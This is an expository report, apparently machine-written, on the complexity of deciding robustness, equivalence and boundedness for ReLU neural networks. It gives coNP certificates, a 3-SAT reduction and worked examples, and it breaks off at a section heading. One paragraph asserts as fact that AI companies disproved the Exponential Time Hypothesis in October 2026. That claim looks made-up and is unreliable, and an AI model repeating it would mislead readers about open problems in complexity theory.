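# Global robustness and sensitivity of ReLU neural networks: the complexity of deciding whether output differences stay bounded

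## ReLU networks and the complexity classes used to sort questions about them

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neural network consists of layers of simple nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. These networks are among the most common models in machine learning. Engineers use neural networks in self-driving cars and power grid management, where they would like a guarantee that a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the output. Such a guarantee is a statement about infinitely many inputs, so testing alone cannot establish it. Computational complexity theory studies how much time an algorithm needs, in the worst case, to decide whether the statement is true of a given network. Deciding most statements of this type is coNP-complete, which means, roughly, that a false statement always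 has a short refutation but nobody knows a fast way to find it.

### The network and its linear regions

A hidden node v with weights w₁, …, wₖ and bias b receives values y₁, …, yₖ from the previous layer, computes z = w₁y₁ + … + wₖyₖ + b, and outputs max(0, z). An output node computes the same kind of sum but leaves out the maximum. Some papers apply the maximum at the outputs too, which changes little, because two ReLU nodes can represent any value z as max(0, z) − max(0, −z). Inputs range over all real vectors, while weights and biases are rational numbers in binary notation, because an algorithm needs a finite description of the network. In this report, "fast" and "short" are relative to the length of that description.

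Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden nodes that computes

N(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ cut the plane into four parts. On each part both hidden nodes keep their state, active (positive) or inactive (zero), and the formula loses its maxima:

| First node | Second node | Where | N(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |
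| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| inactive | active | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ > x₂ | −2x₁ + 2x₂ |
| active | active | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 |

The list of states is called the activation pattern, and the set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region. On each linear region the network computes an affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant. This also holds for networks with more layers. For a fixed pattern, every active node in the first hidden layer outputs its weighted sum and every inactive node outputs 0, so the weighted sums in the second layer are affine in the input. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output.

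A network with s hidden nodes has 2ˢ conceivable activation patterns, though many of them may not occur for any input. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and six hidden nodes in which only seven of the 64 patterns occur and the computed function has three affine pieces. The paper also identifies six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. The definition above, by activation pattern, is the finest of the six and the most convenient for proofs.

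Papers also differ in how they count layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, call a network with one hidden layer a 2-layer network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, use an example network with "five layers", but this count includes the input and output layers, so only three are hidden. From here on, depth means the number of hidden layers, so the example above has depth one.

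### Distances, and one input or all pairs

We need a distance to define a small change, and three are common. For vectors x and y with n coordinates, d₁(x, y) is the sum of the absolute differences |xᵢ − yᵢ|, d₂(x, y) is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), and d∞(x, y) is the largest |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

The distances d₁ and d∞ lead to linear constraints and d₂ does not, which is the important difference for complexity. The condition d∞(x, y) ≤ ε is equivalent to the 2n linear inequalities −ε ≤ xᵢ − yᵢ ≤ ε. For d₁, one adds an auxiliary variable tᵢ for each coordinate and requires tᵢ ≥ xᵢ − yᵢ, tᵢ ≥ yᵢ − xᵢ and t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ ε. The condition d₂(x, y) ≤ ε contains squares of the unknowns, and no finite list of linear inequalities describes a round ball in two or more dimensions. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) limits its coNP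 membership proofs to d₁ and d∞ for this reason.

A network is globally robust for given ε and δ if any two inputs at distance at most ε have outputs at distance at most δ. Local robustness is the same condition with one of the two inputs, x̄, fixed as part of the question. The example network shows the difference for d∞, ε = 1/4 and δ = 1/2. Both hidden nodes are inactive for every input within 1/4 of x̄ = (0, 1/2), so the output there is constantly 0 and the network is locally robust around x̄. But the network is not globally robust for these values, because the inputs (2, 0) and (7/4, 1/4) are at distance 1/4 and their outputs, −3 and −2, differ by more than δ. A check around (0, 1/2) cannot detect this failure because it doesn't cover those inputs.

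### Decision problems and the direction of the question

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, one for each instance. For global robustness, an instance is a network together with ε and δ. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the instance. A problem is in NP if its yes-instances, and only those, have certificates, which are strings of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a Boolean formula, where a typical clause is "a or not-b or c". The certificate is the satisfying assignment. A problem is in coNP if its no-instances, and only those, have such certificates. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is in coNP, since a satisfying assignment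 proves that the answer is no.

A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any polynomial-time algorithm for B then yields one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and its complement, unsatisfiability, is coNP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem would prove P = NP. Nearly everyone expects that P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it, and *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, ranks the question as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Every hardness result for networks therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P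 ≠ NP.

Papers may state a complexity result for a property or for its negation, which can mislead a reader who compares them. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether two different inputs to a ReLU layer share an output, and conclude that deciding injectivity, the absence of such a pair, is coNP-complete. Froese and colleagues (2026) study "positivity", whether some input has an output above 0, which is the negation of the safety property "the output never exceeds 0". *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes verification as a statement about all inputs but loosely calls it "NP-hard", which is correct only in the weaker sense that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

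From here on, "does the property hold?" is the coNP question and "is there a violation?" is the NP question. Global robustness is thus a candidate for coNP, and refuting it means showing that two nearby inputs have distant outputs.

### Classes beyond NP and coNP

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions of the form "is there a y such that for all z …?" (the class Σ₂ᴾ) and "for all y, is there a z such that …?" (Π₂ᴾ), where y and z are short and the remaining condition is easy to check. One question of the first form is whether some smaller network computes the same function as a given network.

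The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP and becomes relevant when a problem involves products of unknowns.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to a parameter k, such as the number of inputs, if an algorithm solves every instance of length L in time f(k)·Lᶜ, where f is any function of k alone and c is a constant. A running time of 2ᵏ·L² meets this definition, but Lᵏ does not because its exponent grows with k, even though it is polynomial in L for each fixed k.

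W[t]-hardness is the usual evidence that a problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm. The classes W[t] are defined through the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit has a satisfying input with exactly k ones, where k is the parameter. W[t] consists of the problems that reduce to this one for circuits of bounded depth in which no path contains more than t gates with three or more inputs. The reduction must keep the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one. The best-known W[1]-complete problem is Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph has k mutually adjacent vertices. If deciding whether a property is violated is W[t]-hard, then deciding whether it holds is coW[t]-hard.

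The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, states that 3-SAT with n variables requires time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it in October 2026 by publishing algorithms whose exponent grows like n·log log n/√(log n), slightly slower than n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes falling back on an older hypothesis, which only excludes exponents such as n^0.99. NP-completeness and W[t]-hardness never depended on ETH, but many precise running-time bounds for network problems did, including the claim that enumerating linear regions is essentially optimal. These bounds now need a different premise. One candidate is a hypothesis about finding cliques in graphs whose vertices form a k × k grid. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) explains that this hypothesis still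 excludes algorithms for Clique in which the exponent of the graph size grows more slowly than k.

### A certificate for a violation

One argument places nearly all of the network properties with linear constraints in coNP. It is simplest for interval verification. An instance of this problem consists of a network, a list of linear inequalities on its input and another on its output, and the property holds if every input satisfying the first list has an output satisfying the second. Wurm shows how to certify a violation.

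The certificate has two parts. One is an activation pattern, a single bit for each hidden node. The other is the number of the output inequality that fails, say c·N(x) ≤ e. The certificate is therefore hardly longer than the list of nodes. To check it, one writes down a system with an unknown for each input coordinate and an unknown yᵥ for the value of each node v. The system contains

- all the input inequalities;
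- for each node v that the pattern marks as active, zᵥ ≥ 0 and yᵥ = zᵥ, where zᵥ is the weighted sum of the unknowns in the previous layer plus the bias;
- for each node v that the pattern marks as inactive, zᵥ ≤ 0 and yᵥ = 0;
- the failure of the chosen output inequality, c·y > e, where y now stands for the output values.

Everything here is linear, because the weights are constants of the instance and only the node values are unknown. The pattern fixes which of the maximum's two branches applies, so the maximum is no longer needed. The result is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

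If the system has a solution, its input part violates the property, because the equations force each yᵥ to equal the value the network computes. Conversely, if some input violates the property, then that input's activation pattern, together with an inequality the input breaks, gives a solvable system. A guessed pattern that belongs to no input, or whose region contains no violation, gives a system without a solution.

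Linear programs usually allow only ≤, ≥ and =, so the strict inequality c·y > e has to be rewritten. One way is to add an unknown t, replace the inequality with c·y ≥ e + t, require t ≤ 1 to bound it above, and maximise t. A violation with the guessed pattern exists exactly if the maximum is positive. The hidden nodes don't need strict inequalities, because the active and inactive rules both give yᵥ = 0 at zᵥ = 0. Sälzer and Lange allow activation functions with jumps, where it matters which piece applies at a breakpoint, and introduce a slack variable for every node.

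For the example network, suppose the property is that N(x) ≤ 1/2 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If the guess is "first node active, second inactive", the system after substitution is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 1/2 + t. The largest possible t is 1/2, at x = (1, 1), where the output is 1, so this two-bit guess is enough to show that the property fails. If the guess is that both nodes are inactive, the output is 0 and t cannot exceed −1/2, so that guess gives no counterexample.

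Global robustness requires two copies of the network, one for each input of the pair, and hence two activation patterns. The input inequalities now require the two inputs to lie within ε of each other. Under d∞, the certificate also names the output coordinate in which the difference exceeds δ, and its sign. Under d₁, it gives a sign for every output coordinate, because a sum of absolute values exceeds δ exactly when some choice of signs makes the signed sum exceed δ. Wurm (2026) observes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that all these arguments are the simplest case of a 1985 theorem by Sontag that links the order of a property's quantifiers to its complexity class.

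Sälzer and Lange pointed out a gap in Katz and colleagues' original argument that finding a violation is in NP. That argument used the violating input itself as the certificate, since one could check it by running the network. But a certificate must have polynomial length, while inputs are real vectors, and some real numbers have no finite description. The argument does not show that a violating input with a short description exists.

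A solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution whose numerators and denominators are of polynomial length. From this, Sälzer and Lange deduce that whenever a violation exists, a short one exists too. The input can therefore serve as a certificate, although the proof of this uses the activation pattern.

They also note that only the nodes with a nonlinear activation require guessing. If the number of these nodes stays below a fixed constant, an algorithm can try every pattern and solve one linear program for each, so the problem is in P. Without such a limit, the same method may have to solve 2ˢ linear programs for a network with s hidden nodes.

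## Global robustness: are outputs within δ whenever inputs are within ε?

Wurm obtains global robustness by imposing the local condition at every input. For a network N with d inputs and m outputs, and with distances measured by d∞, this gives

d∞(x, x̄) ≤ ε implies d∞(N(x), N(x̄)) ≤ δ, for all inputs x and x̄.

Both inputs can be any points in the input space, not just points in a data set or a box. If ε = ∞, every pair of inputs satisfies the premise, so no two outputs of the network may differ by more than δ. Wurm points out that individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar scores, belongs to the same family of conditions.

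Wurm's formula for the global property uses strict inequalities where the local definition uses ≤. In the premise, the choice makes no difference when ε > 0, because N is continuous and any pair of inputs at distance exactly ε is a limit of closer pairs. If the closer pairs have outputs within δ, so does this pair. In the conclusion, the choice matters only if the largest output difference is exactly δ. The rest of this section uses ≤.

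### Refuting robustness with two copies of the network

The certificate from the previous section consists of two activation patterns, an output coordinate and a sign. It defines a linear program that searches for a violation.

Take the earlier example N(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) with ε = 1/4 and δ = 1/2, and guess that both hidden nodes are active at both inputs. There N equals −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1, and the program is to maximise t subject to

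- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≥ x₂, and the same two inequalities for x̄;
- −1/4 ≤ x₁ − x̄₁ ≤ 1/4 and −1/4 ≤ x₂ − x̄₂ ≤ 1/4;
- −(x₁ − x̄₁) + 3(x₂ − x̄₂) ≥ 1/2 + t, and t ≤ 1.

The program attains its maximum, t = 1/2, at x = (7/4, 1/4) and x̄ = (2, 0), the pair already used to refute robustness.

No other guess gives a larger difference. The absolute values of the two coefficients add up to 0, 2, 4 and 4 on the four linear regions, so moving in a straight line from one input to another changes the output by at most four times the d∞ distance between them. This network is therefore globally robust exactly when δ ≥ 4ε.

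For a general network with s hidden nodes, exhaustive search checks up to 4ˢ pairs of patterns and solves 2m linear programs for each. The smallest δ that works for a given finite ε is the largest optimum among these programs, so it is a rational number of polynomial length. Binary search can therefore find it by testing only polynomially many values of δ.

### Reduction to network equivalence

Wurm uses a different method to show that the global problem is in coNP, reducing it to network equivalence. Global robustness concerns only pairs of inputs that are close together, but equivalence concerns all inputs, so the reduction has to build the restriction to close pairs into the network.

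The new network N′ has 2d inputs, x₁, …, x_d and y₁, …, y_d. It first turns each yᵢ into a permitted perturbation:

p(yᵢ) = 2ε·(max(0, yᵢ) − max(0, yᵢ − 1) − 1/2).

This value is −ε for yᵢ ≤ 0, rises in a straight line between 0 and 1, and is ε for yᵢ ≥ 1. As y ranges over all real vectors, the vector p(y) takes every value in the cube [−ε, ε]ᵈ and no value outside it. One copy of N now runs on x and a second copy on x + p(y). For each output coordinate j, two ReLU nodes compute the excess over δ in either direction:

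max(0, N(x + p(y))ⱼ − N(x)ⱼ − δ) and max(0, N(x)ⱼ − N(x + p(y))ⱼ − δ).

If N is globally robust, all 2m values are 0 for every x and y. If some pair x, x̄ violates robustness, then x̄ − x lies in the cube, some y satisfies p(y) = x̄ − x, and one of the values is positive at (x, y). So N is globally robust exactly when N′ computes the same function as a network whose weights and biases are all 0. For ε = ∞ the clamp is unnecessary, and the second copy can run on y directly.

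The size of N′ is linear in the size of N. The clamp needs two ReLU nodes for each yᵢ, two more carry each xᵢ past that layer, and the final layer has 2m nodes. If N has s hidden nodes in ℓ hidden layers, N′ has 2s + 4d + 2m hidden nodes in ℓ + 2 hidden layers.

The clamp in Wurm's paper has a factor of ε where it needs 2ε. The paper gives the range as [−ε, ε], but the expression in brackets only varies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the printed clamp produces perturbations of at most ε/2. This can change the answer, as it does for the example network. With ε = 1/4, perturbations of up to 1/8 change the output by at most 4 · 1/8 = 1/2, which equals δ, so the printed construction gives a network that is 0 everywhere even though N is not globally robust. With the factor 2ε, the input x = (2, 0), y = (0, 1) gives the perturbed point (7/4, 1/4), and the first excess node outputs −2 − (−3) − 1/2 = 1/2.

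Clamping each coordinate separately works for d∞ because a d∞ ball is a cube. Under d₁, the absolute perturbations may add up to at most ε, so the limit on each coordinate depends on the others. One can clamp the coordinates in order, limiting each to the interval [−r, r], where r is ε minus the sum of the absolute values of the earlier clamped coordinates. ReLU nodes can compute the clamped value of yᵢ as max(0, yᵢ + r) − max(0, yᵢ − r) − r, since r is itself a node value. Wurm uses a sequential clamp of this type for local robustness. Clamping in sequence makes the network's depth grow with the number of inputs.

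### A network that counts satisfied clauses

The hardness proof starts from a 3-SAT formula and builds a network that, given an input encoding a truth assignment, outputs the number of clauses the assignment satisfies. The original version has seven layers after the input. Wurm later gave a version with two hidden layers, which is described here.

Let the formula have k variables and n clauses. The network M has one input z_a for each variable a, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The first hidden layer provides a value for the literal a and another for its negation:

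α(a) = 2·max(0, z_a − 1/2) − 2·max(0, z_a − 1),

α(not-a) = 2·max(0, 1/2 − z_a) − 2·max(0, −z_a).

The first is 0 up to z_a = 1/2, rises to 1 at z_a = 1 and stays there. The second is its mirror image, which is 1 up to z_a = 0, falls to 0 at z_a = 1/2 and stays there. Both lie between 0 and 1, and at most one is positive. At z_a = 1/2 both are 0, so the variable counts as neither true nor false.

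The second hidden layer handles the clauses. For a clause C, let s be the sum of the values of its three literals. The clause value is

γ(C) = max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1),

which equals s up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. The output M(z) is the sum of all n clause values. The whole network has 4k + 2n hidden nodes, and an algorithm can write it down in linear time.

If z encodes a truth assignment, every true literal has value 1 and every false literal has value 0. Each satisfied clause then adds 1 to M(z) and each unsatisfied clause adds 0, so M(z) is the number of satisfied clauses.

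No other real input z can do better, because a literal and its negation can't both be partly true. To prove this, we round z to a truth assignment by making each variable a true if z_a > 1/2 and false otherwise. Suppose this assignment does not satisfy a clause C. If C contains a, then z_a ≤ 1/2 and α(a) = 0. If C contains not-a, then z_a > 1/2 and α(not-a) = 0. All three literals of C therefore have the value 0, so C contributes nothing to M(z). Every other clause contributes at most 1, so M(z) is at most the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies.

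The reduction asks whether M is globally robust for ε = ∞ and δ = n − 1/2.

If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment gives the output n, while the input (1/2, …, 1/2) gives 0 because it sets every literal value to 0. These outputs differ by n, which exceeds δ, so M is not globally robust. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment leaves at least one clause unsatisfied, so all outputs lie between 0 and n − 1. No two outputs then differ by more than n − 1, and M is globally robust. Deciding global robustness is therefore at least as hard as deciding unsatisfiability. Since the membership proof shows that the problem is also in coNP, it is coNP-complete. Wurm extends the result to local robustness, interval verification and equivalence through a cycle of reductions.

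The proof needs the input (1/2, …, 1/2) because robustness concerns differences between outputs, so a high output violates it only if some other output is low. Truth assignments alone may not produce a low output, as the eight-clause formula below shows.

#### A satisfiable formula

One example has three clauses over the variables a, b and c: "a or b or c", "not-a or b or not-c" and "not-a or not-b or c". Here n = 3 and δ = 2.5.

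| Input (z_a, z_b, z_c) | a or b or c | not-a or b or not-c | not-a or not-b or c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0.7) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the positive literal values are 0.2 for a, 0.2 for not-b and 0.4 for c. This input rounds to the assignment in the second row, which satisfies two clauses, and its output of 1.2 stays below 2. Robustness fails because the outputs in the first and last rows differ by 3.

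#### The formula with all eight clauses

Over three variables there are eight clauses that contain each variable once, either plain or negated. Each truth assignment violates exactly one of them by making all three of its literals false. For example, a = true, b = false, c = true violates only "not-a or b or not-c". Every assignment therefore satisfies exactly seven clauses, so the formula made of all eight is unsatisfiable. The threshold is δ = 8 − 1/2 = 7.5.

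The output of this network has a simple form. Let u be the value of whichever literal of a is positive at the given input, or 0 if neither is. This is |2z_a − 1|, cut off at 1. Define v and w in the same way for b and c. For each way of picking some of these three literals, exactly one clause contains the picked ones and the negations of the others. Adding up the eight clause values gives

M = u + v + w + min(1, u + v) + min(1, u + w) + min(1, v + w) + min(1, u + v + w),

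where the eighth clause contributes 0. At the eight corners of the cube u = v = w = 1 and the output is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. At (3/4, 3/4, 3/4) all three are 1/2 and the output is 1.5 + 3 + 1 = 5.5. At (1, 1/2, 1/2) only u is positive and the output is 4, the number of clauses that contain the literal a. The minimum is 0, at the centre.

No two outputs differ by more than 7, so the network is globally robust for δ = 7.5. If we compared outputs only at truth assignments, the output would seem constant.

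Deleting the clause "a or b or c" makes the formula satisfiable, because setting all variables to false satisfies the seven remaining clauses. The largest output difference is still 7, but the threshold has dropped to 6.5, so robustness fails.

### Fixed thresholds

The proof uses an infinite ε for convenience, although Wurm's definition of the global problem admits only rational ε. The same argument works for every finite ε ≥ 1/2. The two inputs that refute robustness are a corner of the cube and its centre, which are 1/2 apart in d∞, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, no pair at any distance violates the condition. For a smaller positive ε, one can replace each z_a by z_a/(2ε), which moves the two inputs to distance ε.

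The threshold δ = n − 1/2 depends on the formula and separates two cases that lie close together. For ε ≥ 1/2, the smallest δ for which M is globally robust is the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. If each clause contains three different variables, a random assignment violates it with probability 1/8, so some assignment satisfies at least 7n/8 clauses. Whether M is globally robust is then in doubt only for δ between 7n/8 and n.

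Adding one more node removes this limitation. Wurm's 2026 paper defines g(z) = max(0, M(z) − (n − 1)), which is 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable. If the formula is satisfiable, g is 1 at a satisfying assignment and 0 at the centre. Multiplying g by δ + 1 therefore gives a network whose outputs never differ if the formula is unsatisfiable, and differ by δ + 1 for some pair of inputs within the chosen distance if it is satisfiable. Global robustness is thus coNP-hard for each fixed ε > 0 and δ ≥ 0, so the hardness does not depend on tuning the thresholds to the instance. When δ = 0, global robustness means that N is constant, because any two inputs can be connected by steps no longer than ε and the output cannot change at any step.

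### Is there any finite bound?

Now suppose δ is not given, and we must decide only whether some finite δ exists. For finite ε one always does, because a network has finitely many linear regions, each with a fixed maximum rate of change, and the output difference is at most ε times the largest of these rates. The problem is therefore nontrivial only for ε = ∞, where a finite δ exists exactly when N is bounded.

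Let N₀ be the network obtained from N by setting every bias to 0, including those of the output nodes. Then N is bounded exactly when N₀ outputs 0 on every input. The proof combines two observations that Froese and colleagues used for networks with one hidden layer when they studied surjectivity, which means that a network's output takes every real value.

The first observation is that the biases can change the output only by a limited amount. For a single node, max(0, s + b) and max(0, s) differ by at most |b|, whatever s is. In a deeper network the error from earlier layers enters as well. Let B_u be a bound on the difference between the values of node u in N and in N₀. A node v with bias b_v and incoming weights w_uv then has the bound

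B_v = |b_v| + Σ |w_uv|·B_u,

because taking the maximum with 0 never increases a difference. The inputs are the same in both networks, so their bound is 0, and working through the layers gives a finite bound B for the output. It depends on the weights and biases but not on the input. Hence |N(x) − N₀(x)| ≤ B for every x.

Second, N₀(λx) = λN₀(x) for every λ ≥ 0. N₀ has no biases, so multiplying the values in one layer by λ multiplies every weighted sum in the next layer by λ. The ReLU preserves this factor because max(0, λs) = λ·max(0, s).

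If N₀ is 0 everywhere, then |N(x)| ≤ B for all x, so any two outputs differ by at most 2B. If N₀(x) ≠ 0 for some x, then along the ray through x, |N(λx)| is at least λ|N₀(x)| − B, which grows without limit as λ increases, so no finite δ works. When N has several output coordinates, the argument applies to each one separately.

The signs of N₀ provide more detail. Froese and colleagues use the bias-free network at any depth to test surjectivity, and the two observations also cover the remaining cases. For a single output they are:

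| Values of N₀ | Range of N |
|---|---|
| always 0 | bounded |
| never negative, positive somewhere | bounded below, unbounded above |
| never positive, negative somewhere | bounded above, unbounded below |
| positive somewhere, negative somewhere | every real number |

In the example with two inputs, N₀(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂). N₀ is 2 at (1, 1) and −1 at (1, 0), so N takes every real value. For large λ, N outputs 2λ − 1 at (λ, λ) and −λ − 1 at (λ, 0), matching these signs.

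By contrast, the criterion shows that the 3-SAT network M is bounded regardless of the formula. Without biases, α(a) becomes 2·max(0, z_a) − 2·max(0, z_a) = 0, and α(not-a) cancels in the same way, so all clause values are 0. It is therefore easy to show that a finite δ exists for these networks, but coNP-hard to decide whether δ = n − 1/2 is large enough.

The bound B is far too loose to help with that second question. For the eight-clause network, the recursion allows an error of 3 for each plain literal and 1 for each negated one. A clause with q plain literals therefore has a bound of 3 + 2q on its sum and 7 + 4q on its value. The value bounds for the eight clauses add up to B = 104, which guarantees only that outputs differ by at most 208, while the true maximum is 7.

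Deciding whether a network is bounded therefore reduces to deciding whether a network without biases is identically 0. The reverse reduction also holds, because a network without biases is bounded only if it is identically 0. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time for one hidden layer, but are coNP-complete for two or more.

### Classifiers and the strip of ties

Many networks are classifiers, where each output coordinate represents a class and the network assigns an input to the class with the largest output. It is nearly impossible for such a network to assign the same class to every pair of inputs within ε of each other, although this requirement seems a natural replacement for the δ bound.

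Suppose first that a fixed rule breaks ties, for example in favour of the class with the smallest index, so that every input has exactly one class. Any two inputs can be joined by a straight line divided into steps no longer than ε. If the classifier is globally robust, the class cannot change at any step, so both inputs have the same class. For every ε > 0, then, only a classifier that puts all inputs in the same class is globally robust in this sense.

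Wurm considers a more lenient version in which an input with a tie may count as a member of any of the tied classes, so two inputs within ε of each other need only share a top class. A network with several classes can satisfy this only if wide regions of ties separate them. Suppose class 1 wins outright at an input p and class 2 wins outright at q. On the straight line from p to q, there is a last stretch where class 1 wins outright, followed by a gap of ties and then a stretch where another class wins outright. If the gap were shorter than ε, two inputs on either side of it would be within ε of each other but have no top class in common. So the gap must be at least ε wide.

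Wurm's example of such a network has one input and two outputs, f₁ and f₂ = 1 − f₁. The formula for f₁ contains a misprint. On the interval from 1/2 to 1 it has x − 1, which would make the function jump from 1/2 down to −1/2 at x = 1/2, and no ReLU network can compute a function with a jump. With the piece x in its place, the function is

| Interval | f₁(x) | Top class |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | 0 | 2 |
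| −1 ≤ x ≤ −1/2 | x + 1 | 2 (tie at −1/2) |
| −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 | 1/2 | tie |
| 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 1 (tie at 1/2) |
| x ≥ 1 | 1 | 1 |

One hidden layer with four nodes computes it:

f₁(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x + 1/2) + max(0, x − 1/2) − max(0, x − 1).

Class 2 is the unique winner only for inputs below −1/2, and class 1 only for inputs above 1/2. Two inputs with different unique winners are therefore more than 1 apart, so the classifier is robust for ε = 1, the value Wurm gives.

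That value depends on comparing inputs in pairs. Wurm's formal definition instead requires, for each input x̄, a single class that is a top class throughout the ball of radius ε around x̄. This condition fails for ε = 1 at x̄ = 0, because the ball contains both −1, where class 2 is the only top class, and 1, where class 1 is. Under this definition the strip must be at least 2ε wide, so the example is robust only up to ε = 1/2.

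Wurm considers such functions artificial and does not expect ordinary training to produce them. The structure of linear regions supports this. Inside a linear region, the difference between two outputs is affine, so it is 0 either everywhere or only on a set without thickness, such as a line in the plane. A strip of ties therefore requires entire regions where two outputs have exactly the same coefficients and constant, and small changes to the output weights would normally break that equality. Networks that also apply ReLU at their output nodes are an exception, because two outputs can both be 0 on a whole region. For ordinary classifiers, a useful global definition has to exempt inputs near a class boundary. Solvers do this by imposing the condition only where the network's confidence is high.

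## Robustness at one input, interval verification and network equivalence

Fixing one of the two inputs removes the difficulty with classifiers. A classifier cannot give the same class to every pair of nearby inputs, but it can give a single class to every point in a ball around an input x̄ that lies well inside that class. Most robustness questions in practice have this local form, with a data point as x̄.

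Wurm studies two local properties. Local output robustness is the local robustness defined earlier, which requires the outputs to stay within δ of N(x̄). For local classification robustness, the instance specifies a class j instead of δ, and the property holds if N(x)ⱼ ≥ N(x)ᵢ for every class i and every x within ε of x̄, so j may tie with another class.

Keeping the same class near an input x̄ does not imply that the outputs change little there, or vice versa. A network with outputs (10x, 0) assigns class 1 to every input within distance 1/2 of x̄ = 1, although its first output changes by up to 5 over that range. A network with outputs (x/100, 0) changes by at most 1/200 within distance 1/2 of x̄ = 0, but its class switches at 0.

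### Interval verification and reachability

Below, A is the list of input inequalities in an interval verification instance and B is the list of output inequalities. Reachability uses the same data, but the problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies A has an output that satisfies B, which puts it in NP.

Interval verification fails exactly if some input satisfies A and its output breaks an inequality in B. If B has r inequalities, we can therefore decide interval verification by answering r reachability questions, one for the negation of each inequality. For local classification robustness, A describes the box around x̄ and the negated inequalities are N(x)ᵢ > N(x)ⱼ for the competing classes i. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) note in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, poses its problems in this format.

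The opposite translation needs extra nodes. If no input reaches B, every output violates at least one of the inequalities cₖ·y ≤ eₖ that define B. This condition is an "or", but interval verification only allows inequalities joined by "and". The extra nodes compute the sum of the values max(0, cₖ·N(x) − eₖ), which is positive exactly when N(x) violates at least one of the inequalities, so a single strict inequality on this sum replaces the "or".

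Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that reachability covers every specification that combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". One of their examples asks whether some input in the unit cube has an output y between 1/2 and 3/4 or between 0 and 1/4. A few more nodes can compute

q = max(min(y − 1/2, 3/4 − y), min(y, 1/4 − y)),

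because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a) and min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b). The question then becomes whether q ≥ 0 is reachable. Isac and colleagues use "verification" for the existential question, so their NP results correspond to coNP results about interval verification.

### From equivalence to classification robustness

Two networks are equivalent if they compute the same function on the whole input space. The previous section turned global robustness into a question of this kind, and Wurm builds on this with three more reductions.

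To reduce equivalence to local classification robustness, take networks N₁ and N₂ with m outputs each, run both on the same input x, and let the combined network output the 2m + 1 values

N₁(x)₁ − N₂(x)₁, …, N₁(x)ₘ − N₂(x)ₘ, N₂(x)₁ − N₁(x)₁, …, N₂(x)ₘ − N₁(x)ₘ, 0.

The constant 0 comes from an output node with bias 0 and no incoming connections. If the networks agree at x, all the output values are 0, so class 2m + 1 ties for the largest value. If they differ in some coordinate, one of the two differences for that coordinate is positive and exceeds the constant, so class 2m + 1 is not a top class. Therefore N₁ and N₂ are equivalent if and only if class 2m + 1 is a top class at every input, which is local classification robustness around x̄ = 0 with ε = ∞.

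A finite radius also works. If the networks differ anywhere, the linear programming argument for short certificates shows that they differ at an input of polynomial length. The coordinates of that input are at most 2ᵖ in absolute value, where p is polynomial in the length of the instance. Setting ε = 2ᵖ therefore gives the same answer, and 2ᵖ has only p + 1 binary digits.

### From classification robustness to output robustness

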